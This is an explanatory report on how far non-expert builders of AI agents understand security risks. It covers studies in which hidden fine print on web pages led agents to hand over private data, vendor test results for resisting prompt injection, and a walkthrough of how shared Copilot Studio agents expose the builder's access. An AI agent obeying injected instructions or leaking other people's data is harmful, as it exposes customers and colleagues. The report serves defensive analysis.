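It succeeded in 74% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 72% with DeepSeek-V3, 67% with GPT-4o, 59% with Llama 3.3 and 41% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rate was lowest with OpenAI's Operator, at 18%. But Operator stopped or asked for confirmation whenever it encountered sensitive information, even when the task required that information, and it finished between 26% and 51% of its tasks across the six kinds of attack.

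These results count against both beliefs, because the researchers had instructed every agent to be privacy-conscious and to act with the greatest discretion, yet the agents often followed the commands in the fine print. The researchers did not test agents without this instruction, so it may have prevented some leaks.

Chen and colleagues think the fine print worked because it gave a reason for collecting the data. This fits GPT-4o, which gave up private information in only 23% of tasks when the page just had an extra box for it, but not Claude, which filled in the extra box 77% of the time without being given a reason. All these models date from May 2024 to March 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the method of attack is still relevant.

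### What the people in that experiment did

Chen and colleagues also recruited 39 American adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person pretended to be the fictional man and did six tasks of the same kind on the same hostile pages, without building, supervising or watching an agent.

Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the privacy policy that contained the commands, and 35 went on to enter private information that the task didn't call for, a higher failure rate than any agent's. Chen and colleagues conclude that human oversight can't be relied on to catch such attacks. They may be right, but clicking through a privacy policy while doing a task is different from checking an agent's work, and the private information didn't belong to a real person. Their comparison of people and agents on the paid membership is harder to use, because the paper reports people's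 failure rate as 36% in the text and 77% in the results table.

Before and after each task, the participants also rated how willing they would be to hand it to an AI agent. Their willingness started high and did not change significantly after any of the six attacks. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that people have little awareness of the risks of delegating.

The result can't support a claim that strong. The participants hadn't seen an agent fail, and Chen and colleagues suggest they may not have realised anything was wrong with the pages. People who looked up a booking without noticing a problem had no reason to think worse of AI agents. With only 39 people facing each attack, the study could also have missed a modest change.

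It seems safe to conclude only that people, including builders, learn nothing from an attack that nobody notices. If a hostile email gets the shop's agent to send out another customer's address, and the agent then goes back to answering questions about deliveries, the owner will probably trust it just as much the next day.

### Asking for security in the prompt

Some builders use a model to write a whole application. They also expect the model to obey them, so when they ask for a secure application, they assume they have received one.

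Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested how asking coding agents for security affects the applications they build. He wrote descriptions of 100 web applications, from a page that greets visitors by name to systems with several kinds of user. Claude Code and Codex each built every application twice, from prompts that were identical except that one ended with a paragraph of security requirements. The requirements included properly protecting passwords, checking that users could reach only their own records, and keeping secrets out of the code. Automatic scanners then examined all 400 applications.

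The paragraph reduced the number of problems that scanners reported by roughly a third, from about 20 per application to about 13.5, and the benefit was about the same for both agents. Most of the improvement came from basic settings that the agents otherwise neglected, such as those that protect login cookies. Serious problems in the code that the agents wrote themselves fell by nearly half, from 103 to 54.

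Yet the total number of serious problems rose from 301 to 398. To meet the requirements, the agents added more packages of other people's code, about six per application instead of three, and packages come with known flaws or depend on others that have them. The packages were no worse on average than before. Andročec traced the extra warnings to three packages, and found that 12 applications using only alternatives to them had no serious package warnings. That comparison came after the fact and involved few applications, but it suggests that naming the right packages would help, though a non-expert wouldn't know which ones to name.

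The agents also treated the requirements as a list of features to build. Among 38 pairs of applications built from descriptions with no users or accounts, 36 included a package for logins or sessions when the prompt asked for security, compared with 17 when it didn't. In obeying the prompt, the agents built things that nobody had asked for and that somebody now has to keep up to date.

An instruction to a coding agent is likely to work better than the shop owner's "never reveal" because the agent only has to follow it once, while writing the code. If the agent does the job properly, the finished program checks every visitor in the same way, and no visitor can talk it out of checking. Someone still has to test that the check works.

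Andročec's figures count what scanners reported, and he did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of it. The experiment also had no human participants. He wrote the paragraph himself, with a specialist's knowledge of what to ask for, whereas a beginner might write only "make it secure". He cites a benchmark, BaxBench, in which a general reminder about security helped only the models that reason before answering. A beginner may therefore not get the full reduction of a third.

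### How people write instructions

Most of the evidence so far is about what agents do, and hardly any of it measures what non-expert builders believe. Tenable's builders were security researchers, and Yue is an expert. Chen and colleagues asked ordinary people how willing they were to delegate, but not what they thought an agent would do with a hostile page.

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, the best-known study of how beginners write prompts, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people without AI expertise try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. The participants experimented haphazardly instead of testing systematically, drew general conclusions from too few examples, and carried over expectations from giving instructions to other people. The study wasn't about security, and it predates most of the agents discussed here. The models of the time were also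 much worse at following instructions, so a beginner today would find the task easier. But the same habits would cause trouble for someone securing an agent. For example, a builder might try one hostile email, see the agent refuse, and conclude from that single case that the instruction works.

An experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Andročec cites, comes closer to comparing how secure people think their work is with how secure it actually is. Participants who solved security-related programming tasks with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. However, they were writing code, not configuring an agent for other people to use.

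In the interviews with people interested in OpenClaw, some also assumed that an agent would check with them before each meaningful action. That assumption concerns how agents behave by default, so it doesn't show how far those people would trust an instruction they had written themselves. A direct test would ask builders to predict how often an agent will break each of their rules, then run the agent and count the violations.

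Even if such a test found that most builders expect too much, blaming them would be harsh. Users of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for people who don't program, were supposed to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. VentureBeat reports that Willison did not think it fair to ask this of them.

### How often attacks still succeed

The models have improved enormously, which is a good reply to all of this. A builder who expected GPT-4o to obey nobody else was badly wrong, but one who expects the same of a model from late 2026 is nearly right.

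OpenAI tests its models against an automated attacker that it also uses to train them. When the attacker plants instructions in outside content, GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attacker plays a user trying to override higher-ranking instructions, such as the builder's, Astra resists 99.99% of the time. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, gave the models a harder test based on 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for its predecessor.

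Anthropic's models have done even better on a Gray Swan test, though the set of attacks may not have been the same. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent worked in 129 test scenarios. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet against indirect injection. Earlier in the year, VentureBeat cited an Anthropic safety document in reporting that persistent attackers got through more than half the time.

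Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample of all possible attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% by the usual statistical rule. A real attacker can also try attacks outside the sample. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that percentages like OpenAI's measure success in the company's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. They could overstate the shop's risk if its attackers are clumsy, or understate it if one of them is very good.

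If OpenAI's figure of 0.21% is right, about one attack in 476 succeeds. If the shop received 100 hostile emails a year, one would get through roughly every five years. With the older GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly four would get through each year, and a builder who picks an older model to save money gets that model's higher failure rate.

The harm from one successful attack in five years depends on what the agent can do. If the lookup tool returns only the sender's own orders, the shop loses very little, and even the older model's failure rate might be tolerable. If the agent can open the entire database and send email to anyone, one successful attack could expose every customer. The owner would then need a failure rate far below 0.21%, which no system card guarantees. The same reasoning applies to each payment or other irreversible action the agent can take.

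An attacker sees a 0.21% success rate differently from any single owner, because the attacker doesn't need any particular shop's agent to fail. Someone who sends one hostile email to each of 100,000 agents can expect about 210 successes, and sending the emails costs almost nothing.

Better models also make the remaining risk harder for a builder to discover. Suppose the shop owner is unusually careful and tests the agent with 20 hostile emails, each as good as one from OpenAI's automated attacker. If each email succeeds or fails independently, at least one would probably succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, but there is a 96% chance that none would succeed against Astra. After seeing every attack fail, the owner would be more certain than before that the agent obeys nobody else, and would have less reason to restrict what it can access.

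## The case that builders judge their own risks reasonably

The shop owner may have no mistaken beliefs worth correcting. Perhaps the owner knows that the agent can open every order and that a hostile email might fool it, but considers this unlikely enough to accept. Security researchers count the ways a setup could go wrong, while a builder wants to know how often it does go wrong, how much harm that does, and how much work it would take to prevent. A builder who ignores security advice may have answered those questions better than the person who gave it.

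The best evidence for this view comes from two studies of IFTTT, a service where people write trigger-action rules. In 2017, researchers reported that half of the rules they examined were potentially unsafe. Three years later, several of the same researchers studied rules that people had actually installed and found that few were likely to hurt anyone.

### Secrecy and integrity violations

In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues examined IFTTT's rules, formerly called recipes and now called applets. For both the trigger and the action of each recipe, they asked who could know that the event had happened and who could cause it.

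The answer to the first question is a secrecy label. An event is private if only the user knows about it, and public if anyone can know about it. The two labels in between are "restricted physical", for events that people nearby can notice, such as a lamp coming on, and "restricted online", for events that a limited audience can see, such as a post to Facebook friends.

The answer to the second question is an integrity label, which ranges from trusted, when only the user can cause the event, to untrusted, when anybody can. People in the house and online contacts are again in between. The researchers added "trusted other" for sources that outsiders can't easily manipulate, such as a weather service, and "untrusted group" for events that require many people, such as a post rising to the top of a Reddit forum.

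A secrecy violation occurs when a rule passes information from a trigger that few people can observe to an action that a wider or different group can observe. An integrity violation occurs when a less trusted trigger controls a more trusted action, so that outsiders can cause something the user should have decided.

The rule "if an email arrives with an attachment, save the attachment to a cloud folder" contains an integrity violation because an untrusted trigger causes a trusted action. Anyone who has the address can send an email, but only the owner should be able to put files in the folder. A stranger's malicious file could be copied to every device that syncs with the folder, where it would no longer look like something from a suspicious email.

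Whether the same rule leaks private information depends on the folder's sharing setting. If the folder is private, like the email, nothing has leaked, but if the owner shares it with housemates, they can read the attachments. A program that can't see the sharing settings has to label the folder both private and shared, and record a possible violation.

Surbatovich and colleagues applied this method to all 19,323 unique recipes that users had shared publicly by May 2016. They found at least one kind of violation in 9,637 recipes (49.9%). In 7,150 recipes (37%), the violation was definite, meaning it remained whichever of the possible labels was right.

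Researchers examined a random sample of 200 flagged recipes by hand and could think of no realistic harm from a little over a third of them. One of these added a line to a text file whenever a smart switch turned off. Someone with access to the switch could in theory fill the owner's storage, but each line would add only a few bytes.

Surbatovich and colleagues had data on recipes but not on the people who used them, so they didn't know whose folder was shared or what anyone had intended. They acknowledged that a person who posts their step count to Twitter may well want others to see it, but they still concluded that users needed to be told about the risks.

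### What people had installed

*How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020) studied 28 people recruited through online home-automation forums. With their permission, the researchers copied the applets from their accounts. Each person had at least five applets, and 25 of the 28 had made some of their own, so they had built rules, though not AI agents. The researchers did not record whether participants had any security training. The 28 people had 732 applets in total, which the researchers analyzed as 743 separate rules because a few applets performed several actions.

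An updated version of the automated method flagged 57% of the rules. The researchers then read the titles people had given their rules, considered what each rule could really do, and found mundane explanations for most of the flags. Nearly two-thirds of the rules with integrity violations only wrote to a log or notified the user. The method had flagged "Text me if the CDC reports a zombie outbreak" because in principle anyone might control a news feed, but this feed presumably came from the American public health agency. Participants said none of the cloud folders and documents they were asked about was shared with anyone.

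The researchers judged that just over 3% of all the rules could realistically leak something secret and that 8.6% posed a serious integrity risk. Both figures lean toward overstating the risk. About two-thirds of the integrity risks were rules that started an automation on another service, which the researchers couldn't inspect and therefore treated as risky. A clearer integrity risk was a voice command that switched off an outdoor alarm, because a burglar might be able to shout it from outside.

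The participants held much the same opinion. All but one thought their applets worked as expected and were safe. Near the end of the survey, the researchers explained secrecy and integrity violations in everyday language, and only six of the 28 then changed their view. The others still cared about harm, though they didn't expect it. When asked about specific mishaps, such as an applet posting private information online, participants said in 87% of their answers that they would be at least slightly upset.

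Four participants did report harm or applets that misbehaved, but none of these cases involved an attacker. One person's door unlocked itself while they were at Disneyland because the phone's first location reading had placed them at home. Another set up a rule incorrectly, which flooded his own Twitter account with posts.

This is good evidence that builders judge their risks reasonably, with two reservations. The sample was small and unusual. Of the 28 participants, 27 were men and most had degrees, and people whose applets had caused them trouble may have stopped visiting home automation forums. The study also shows only that participants were right on the whole, not that they could tell a risky applet from a safe one. Someone who assumed that every applet was safe would be right about nearly nine in ten of these without judging any of them. Cobb and colleagues don't report whether the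 six people who grew more cautious were the ones with the riskiest applets.

### The people around the rule

Participants' real rules also included a kind of harm that the labels didn't cover. One participant had a rule that created a journal entry whenever it detected a particular person. Only the owner receives this information, so the rule doesn't count as a secrecy violation, but it gives the owner a record of someone else's comings and goings. Another participant's rules flipped a switch when certain phones joined or left his home network, and one of them belonged to a sitter.

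Cobb and colleagues call these people incidental users. They can be relatives, visitors, employees or neighbours, and may not know that a rule is recording them. Of the 743 rules, 162 (22%) were of types especially likely to respond to such people, and the automated check had passed 53 of those as safe. The researchers saw no sign that anyone was spying on purpose, but they had surveyed only the rules' owners, not the incidental users.

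Jia, who co-wrote both studies, said in the talk *(Bridging) the Gap between Formal Information Flow Security Analysis and Real-World Applications* that a rule may violate the model without doing harm, and that one that passes may still be unsafe. An owner can be right about the risk to themselves without having thought about the risk to the sitter.

### Concern that depends on the question

Saeidi, Calvert and colleagues (2022), in *If This Context Then That Concern*, surveyed 386 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the answers of 353 after removing those that looked careless. More than three-quarters of the people recruited had used at least one IFTTT applet, but in the survey they rated applets that the researchers described, not ones they had set up. Each person rated their concern about seven of 49 smart-home applets, from 1 (not at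 all concerned) to 5 (extremely concerned).

The average concern rating was 2.42, and "not at all concerned" was the most common answer, at 41%. Saeidi and colleagues regard this as a failure to notice risks, because all 49 applets had some potential for harm. But they had left out any applet for which two researchers couldn't think of a risk. Cobb and colleagues had already shown that most risks a researcher can think of are unlikely to materialise, so an average of 2.42 might be about right.

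The participants also drew sensible distinctions. They worried more about applets that sent the user's location to an online service than about the rest, with average concern of 3.26 against 2.24. Concern about who used an applet rose from 2.16 for a spouse to 2.67 for visitors and 3.02 for outsiders. Participants also worried more about night than morning, and more about devices in bedrooms and bathrooms than in kitchens and living rooms.

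They did much worse with information that leaks indirectly. One applet sent an email each time the thermostat switched to "away", which creates a record of when the house is empty, yet participants expressed slight concern or none in 68% of their answers. Concern rose when the survey asked about the applet's surroundings, such as where the device was and who might be nearby. Every participant became more concerned about at least one such circumstance. Part of that increase comes from the method. The researchers compared one initial rating with the highest of several later ones, so anyone whose answers merely wavered would appear to have grown more worried.

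The written answers are more convincing. One participant pointed out that a visitor near the voice assistant could tell it to turn the cameras off. Participants could see this kind of danger when a question directed them to it, but they often missed it when they had only a plain description of the applet. About 14% of their explanations also contained a misconception, often confusing reading from an account with controlling it. One person worried that somebody who got into their email could turn off their security system, but the applet only sent an email after the system had been turned off.

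### When ignoring advice makes sense

The economic argument for this view comes from *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009). Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that ordinary users who ignored security advice about passwords and fraudulent websites were behaving rationally.

If an attack does harm H to each victim, and a precaution reduces a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, the precaution is worth taking only if its burden is less than Δp × H. People who give advice tend to compare the burden with H instead. If one person in a hundred becomes a victim each year, H is a hundred times the average yearly harm across everyone.

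In one of Herley's examples, an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average user therefore loses six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. A precaution that takes two seconds a day takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. Herley also estimated that phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal logins, cost each American internet user about 33 cents a year. Someone on the minimum wage earned that in under three minutes, and banks usually refunded the victims anyway. The reasoning still applies, though the figures are long out of date.

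The shop owner can do the same calculation. In this example, the attack success rates come from OpenAI's tests, and the other numbers are made up. The precaution is to read each of the agent's replies before it goes out. With 30 replies a day at 20 seconds each, this takes ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year. If the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, the precaution costs $1,825 a year.

If the shop again receives 100 hostile emails a year and uses GPT-6 Astra, about 0.21 attacks a year will succeed. If each successful attack costs the owner $2,000 in refunds and lost time, the expected loss is $420 a year. Even if reading every reply stopped every attack, it would cost more than four times what it saved, so the owner is right not to do it.

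The answer changes if the agent runs on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, against which nearly four of the 100 emails would succeed. It also changes if each successful attack exposes 500 customers, who each lose an hour, also worth $30, dealing with it.

| Expected loss per year | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's losses only ($2,000 per attack) | $420 | $7,540 |
| Owner's and customers' losses ($17,000 per attack) | $3,570 | $64,090 |

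Only the first of these four figures is below $1,825. An owner could easily misjudge which part of the table applies to them, because few owners know their model's failure rate or how many hostile emails they receive.

By contrast, restricting the lookup tool so that it returns only the sender's own orders might take two hours, once, and cost $60. Even in the cheapest case, this pays for itself within a year if it prevents one successful attack in seven. An owner who had to pay a developer $1,000 would need more than two years to recover the money. Herley's argument is therefore a strong defence of builders who won't take on a daily chore, but a much weaker one of builders who skip a setting they could change in an afternoon.

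The table also shows why considering only the owner is not enough. Herley used the economist's term "externalities", meaning costs that fall on somebody else, mainly for the time that crime and security advice take from ordinary users. With the shop's agent, the owner imposes the cost. Leaving the replies unread saves the owner $1,825 a year, while the customers can expect to lose time worth $3,150. The decision may still be rational for the owner, as polluting a river can be for a factory.

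### Whether the defence carries over to agents

The shop's agent is about as bad as a rule can be under the 2017 labels, because anybody can trigger it, it opens private records, and it sends its replies to whoever wrote in. The same is true of nearly every agent that answers strangers and has access to private data, so the labels can't separate careful builders from careless ones.

Cobb and colleagues got around this problem by asking how much damage each rule could do, which was possible because a rule always performs the same action. They set aside 76 of the secrecy violations because the action, such as switching a lamp on or off, could reveal so little. But an agent's reply can contain anything the agent has read. Cobb and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker often had to know about a rule to exploit it. But a stranger who writes to the shop's agent can ask for another customer's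 order in ordinary English without knowing how the owner set it up.

Combinations of an agent's tools are also harder to judge than combinations of IFTTT rules. IFTTT rules can form chains in which one rule's action triggers the next. In an example from Surbatovich and colleagues, one rule saves any photo in which a friend has tagged the user, and another publishes every saved photo on the web, so the friend can publish photos in the user's name. When the researchers simulated typical collections of rules, the chains were usually only two rules long. An agent picks its tools as it runs, so its builder would have to judge every combination, including ones the agent hasn't tried yet.

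People judge many risks well without understanding the mechanism, by learning from what happens to them. The man who flooded his Twitter account found out quickly, but the owner of an agent that leaks an address in an otherwise normal reply gets no such signal. Interviews with people interested in OpenClaw suggest that many couldn't say what an add-on was able to do, so they would have had little basis for estimating its risk.

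The defence still holds for some agents. A hobbyist who runs one on a spare computer, with its own email account and nothing valuable connected, is mostly risking their own time. The IFTTT research suggests they may well be right to ignore a long list of security recommendations. The defence is much weaker for the shop owner, whose customers are in the position of the sitter, or for an employee who shares an agent with two hundred colleagues.

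### Apps that anyone could break into

A builder's judgement should show in what the builder puts online. The largest audit of this kind, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), covers applications, not agents. The applications were "vibe-coded", meaning that people described what they wanted and left almost all of the programming to an AI tool.

The researchers searched GitHub for traces that two such tools, Claude Code and Lovable, leave in a project. They kept the projects that the AI had started and in which it had written at least 90% of the code, which left 9,041. Of these, 984 were live web applications, and the researchers picked 200 at random. Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws, many of them duplicates. After the duplicates were merged, an AI agent used harmless test attacks to check whether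 each flaw could be exploited. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining flaws and counted only those that both agreed an attacker could use.

This left 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. The most common type was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they have no permission for. It affected 64% of the applications, including a healthcare provider's site that exposed a large amount of customer information.

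These numbers don't prove that builders judge risk badly, though they look like strong evidence of it. A flaw can be exploitable without any attacker having exploited it, and some of these applications may have had no real users and no data worth stealing. The researchers also didn't establish who the builders were, so the sample may include many professional developers. It covers only projects with public code.

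Over half of the flaws (55.5%) came from what the researchers call hidden security rules, requirements that the application needed but the user's request didn't mention, such as checking a visitor's input before using it. Less than 1% came from an unsafe instruction, although the researchers could count those only where the instruction had survived in the project's files. If most builders had weighed the dangers and accepted them, there might be more traces of that decision. It seems more likely that most builders never considered the risks. However, the researchers worked from code and didn't interview anyone.

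The effort of prevention doesn't explain much either. Deng and colleagues recreated the situations in which 70 of the flaws had arisen and gave a coding agent the same tasks. With a short request of the kind a beginner might write, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. When the request added that the result should be ready for production, the rate fell to 11.0%. Adding those words takes a few seconds, so builders who leave them out save almost no effort. More likely, they don't know the words help, which would be hard to guess because a longer request with detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%.

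### Counting exposed agents

The available counts for agents themselves come from internet scans of OpenClaw. Censys found about 21,000 exposed copies on January 31, 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Their owners had not followed OpenClaw's advice to use a protected connection, but most of the control pages required a token, which works like a password, before a visitor could do anything. An owner who skipped the protected connection but kept the token may have made a reasonable decision, or may just have left the default settings alone.

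Other scans produced higher numbers. SecurityScorecard, a security company, found more than 40,000 exposed copies in its first 24 hours of scanning. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 12,812 of those were open to an attack that lets an outsider run commands on the machine. The counts also differ. According to longform.social (2026), SecurityScorecard's figure had reached 135,000 in February, while Censys found 63,070 at the end of March.

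Evidence of actual harm is much thinner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard had linked 549 exposed copies, about 1.4% of the total, with earlier breach activity. These links don't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw, although the magazine presents them as a sign that attacks are already happening. The breach could have come first or involved another program at the same address. In SecurityScorecard's *What are the real security risks of agentic AI and OpenClaw*, Jeremy Turner, the company's head of threat intelligence, said it was "only a matter of time" before attackers actively exploited the exposed copies, which suggests he hadn't yet seen it happen on any scale. He also said the danger depended on how many permissions the owners had granted, which a scan can't measure.

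Attackers are looking for OpenClaw and other AI tools. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which monitors attacks on the internet, published records from a decoy computer that received 52 queries for them between March 10 and April 13. A decoy has no owner who can lose anything, so the records show attempts but not losses.

### What would settle it

Herley complained in 2009 that nobody knew how many people lost an account because of a weak password, and that experts therefore had no basis for telling users they had miscalculated. Neither side of the debate over builders has that kind of data for agents. The famous incidents don't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many ran for months without trouble.

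Researchers would need to follow a random sample of deployed agents for a year or more. At the start, each builder would estimate the chance of a serious incident and how much it would cost. The researchers would record the agent's permissions and how much time the builder spent on precautions, then count the incidents and losses. Unnoticed leaks would be the hardest to count. If the agent worked for a shop, the researchers could detect some leaks by adding invented customers to the shop's database, each with an email address used nowhere else, and checking whether those addresses received any mail. They would also have to ask real customers and colleagues about their losses, because the builder's records would miss most of these.

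If builders' estimates are accurate and they bear most of the losses themselves, security experts should not intervene. If the estimates are accurate but customers bear the losses, teaching builders about risk would achieve little, and making them pay for the damage might work better. The strongest evidence against builders' judgment would be that those whose agents have few restrictions expect no more trouble than those with restricted agents, but have much more.

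## The case that platform defaults matter more than builders' beliefs

The shop owner may never have estimated the risk, and may have just accepted the product's default connection to the order database. Someone who never opens a setting has no belief about it, so the product's designers have in effect made the decision.

A default is the setting that applies when the builder does nothing. Suppose 1,000 employees each build an agent and share it with colleagues, and one builder in ten changes the default login setting. If agents use the builder's login by default, 900 of them will give everyone who uses them the builder's access. If they use each user's login by default, only 100 will. Changing the default from the builder's login to the user's would therefore stop 800 agents from sharing the builder's access, even if no builder learned anything about security.

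These numbers are made up, and the argument depends on how many builders leave the setting alone. If the safer setting is so inconvenient that six in ten builders switch away from it, 600 agents still share their builders' access. Copilot Studio is the best place to look for evidence because Microsoft has changed its defaults and critics have documented the changes.

### Ten common misconfigurations

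In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described ten mistakes they repeatedly see in agents built with low-code tools. Nine fall into five groups, and one involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data.

| Group | Misconfiguration | Microsoft's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | The whole organization, or a large part of it, can use the agent | Broad sharing is quick, and often nothing limits it |
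| Authentication | Anyone with the link can use the agent without signing in | The builder turned sign-in off for a test, left a default alone or thought sign-in was optional |
| Credentials | The agent uses the builder's login for everyone | This is convenient during testing, and certain tools do it by default |
| Credentials | The agent's configuration contains passwords or keys | The builder pasted them in while fixing a problem and left them there |
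| Outbound actions | The agent can email outsiders, or the model chooses the recipient | The builder added email for tests or notifications and never restricted it |
| Outbound actions | The agent sends web requests directly, bypassing the controls in standard connectors | The builder copied a sample request or wanted flexibility |
| Abandonment | Unused agents, connections or actions still work | Teams concentrate on active agents and forget the rest |
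| Abandonment | The agent's owner has left or no longer has an account | Nobody took over |
| Abandonment | Nobody reviews the agent's MCP tools | They were on by default, came from another agent or outlasted their purpose |

The tenth mistake is leaving an agent's instructions missing or incomplete, which makes it easier for a hostile user to influence the agent. Better instructions are worth writing, but they protect less than the other fixes because the model can fail to follow them. The AI travel agent that Tenable built had strict instructions and still gave out card numbers.

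Microsoft's explanations only partly support the case for defaults. Three of them mention a default, but most involve speed, testing or forgetfulness, and one is the mistaken belief that sign-in is optional. Microsoft doesn't say how its researchers learned the builders' reasons, or whether the builders had any security training. It also doesn't say how many agents have each problem, and its article promotes Microsoft Defender, the security product that searches for these problems.

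### The help-desk agent

Microsoft illustrates the list with an imaginary help-desk agent. Someone on the support team gives the agent simple instructions and connects it to a company database through an MCP tool so that it can look up customer information. The agent needs some access to be useful, but the tool may reach more of the database than the job requires. If the tool uses the builder's login, everyone who talks to the agent can get the data that the builder is allowed to see.

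The builder then shares the agent within the company. Colleagues on the help desk need it, but people with unrelated jobs may now be able to query customer records too.

Finally, the builder decides that the agent doesn't need authentication, wrongly assuming that sharing it internally keeps outsiders out and that the data belongs to employees. Without a sign-in step, anyone who gets the link can use the agent, and the database holds information about customers. If the builder later changes jobs, the agent can keep answering with nobody responsible for it.

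Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten problems but doesn't say which ones. Its description clearly includes broad sharing, missing authentication and an MCP tool. Whether the agent has any of the other problems depends on details such as whose login the tool uses.

The example supports the case for defaults less than it seems to. Copilot Studio now requires sign-in unless the builder turns it off, and it warns builders who do so, both during design and at publication. This builder must have overridden a safe default because of a mistaken belief. The product still contributed by letting one employee remove sign-in from an agent with access to customer records. Microsoft says security teams rarely get an alert when someone creates an agent like this.

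### How a colleague gains the builder's access

One setting controls whether people have to sign in to an agent, and another controls whose login its tools use. An agent can therefore check everyone's identity and still give them all the builder's access. Microsoft's documentation, which calls the builder the "maker", explains how this happens. For example, a manager might build an agent to answer questions about holiday policy, using a folder that also contains salary reviews. If the agent's tools use the manager's login, employees who sign in could see the salary reviews too.

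1. The manager adds a tool for reading the folder and signs in to the file service to authorize it.
2. In the tool's settings, the manager selects "Maker-provided credentials" instead of "End user credentials".
3. The manager publishes the agent and shares it with two hundred colleagues.
4. A colleague signs in to the agent as themselves and asks what somebody else earns.
5. The model requests the salary review. The tool presents the manager's credentials to the file service, which checks whether the manager may open the file and returns it.
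6. The salary is now in the text the model receives, and the agent can include it in its reply.

The colleague could not have opened the file directly, and did not need prompt injection to get its contents from the agent. If the manager had chosen "End user credentials", the agent would have asked the colleague to sign in to the file service, and the service would have refused to open the review. The colleague may also be able to change or delete files through the agent, if the manager's login allows it and the tool supports those actions. Leaks of this kind are hard to trace because, as Zenity's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerabilities* points out, everyone who uses such an agent looks like the builder.

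### Whose login is the default

Microsoft's February article contradicts itself about whose credentials tools use by default. It says builders may use their own credentials because "it is the default setting of certain tools", but then says Copilot Studio's tools use the end user's credentials by default. Different people may have written the two statements. A shorter version of the article, which credits only Microsoft's security researchers, lacks the second statement, while the longer version also credits the Copilot Studio team.

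Both statements are partly true, because the default depends on the tool. Microsoft's documentation lists end-user credentials as the default for automated workflows and for connectors, which link an agent to services such as email and file storage. It also says that agents start out shared with no one and require a Microsoft sign-in.

The computer use tool, which operates a Windows computer with a virtual mouse and keyboard, has the opposite default. Microsoft's instructions for this preview feature list maker-provided credentials as the default and warn that anyone using a shared agent "can act with the original author's access" on that machine. The tool can also operate any website or application by default, unless the builder turns on a setting that restricts it to an approved list.

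Event triggers start an agent when something happens elsewhere, such as an email arriving. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, they can only use the builder's credentials, and Copilot Studio shows a warning about this before the agent goes live. This restriction may be changing, since Dynamics Communities' *Power Platform 2026 Release Wave 1* lists triggers that use end-user credentials among the year's planned features.

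The shop's agent would need such a trigger because when a customer emails at three in the morning, no employee is there to sign in, and the customer has no account with the order system. A different preselected option wouldn't help, but giving the agent its own account might, if somebody restricts what that account can access.

Even a security specialist can misjudge whose credentials an agent's tools use by default. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security company BeyondTrust says that Copilot Studio "defaults to the creator's own credentials for a tool's connection." Microsoft's documentation supports his claim for computer use but contradicts it for connectors. A help-desk employee could hardly know the default without checking each tool.

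### How the defaults changed

Copilot Studio used to be much more permissive. In the spring of 2024, new agents by default let anyone with the link use them without signing in. Zenity, which sells security software for such agents, wrote that builders had to choose an authentication method and then tick a box requiring users to log in to close an agent to the public.

Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer and a former Microsoft security architect, presented these criticisms at the Black Hat security conference that August. Black Hat's summary of his talk, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), blamed "insecure defaults" and overly permissive plugins. In Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024), he described how a builder's identity could become part of an agent that strangers could use over the internet without logging in.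 He said Microsoft had fixed the issues he found and given administrators new controls.

The defaults for credentials and sign-in seem to have changed at different times. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), which Bargury posted to accompany the talk, says that maker credentials had been "the default for many months", implying they no longer were. According to Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors (preview) in Copilot Studio*, connectors asked each user for their own login by February 2025. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* says that mandatory sign-in came after the talk, as part of Microsoft's response.

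If defaults matter most, the share of exposed agents should be much lower among those built after the changes than among earlier ones. Nobody has published figures that would show this. Bargury told Dark Reading in 2024 that his team had found tens of thousands of open agents. *Agentic Recon* also reports finding tens of thousands of agents, but its count includes ones that might require a sign-in. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy* repeated a Zenity estimate that the average large American company had about 3,000 such bots, 63% of them discoverable online. An outsider can discover an agent without being able to use it, so that figure doesn't measure exposure either.

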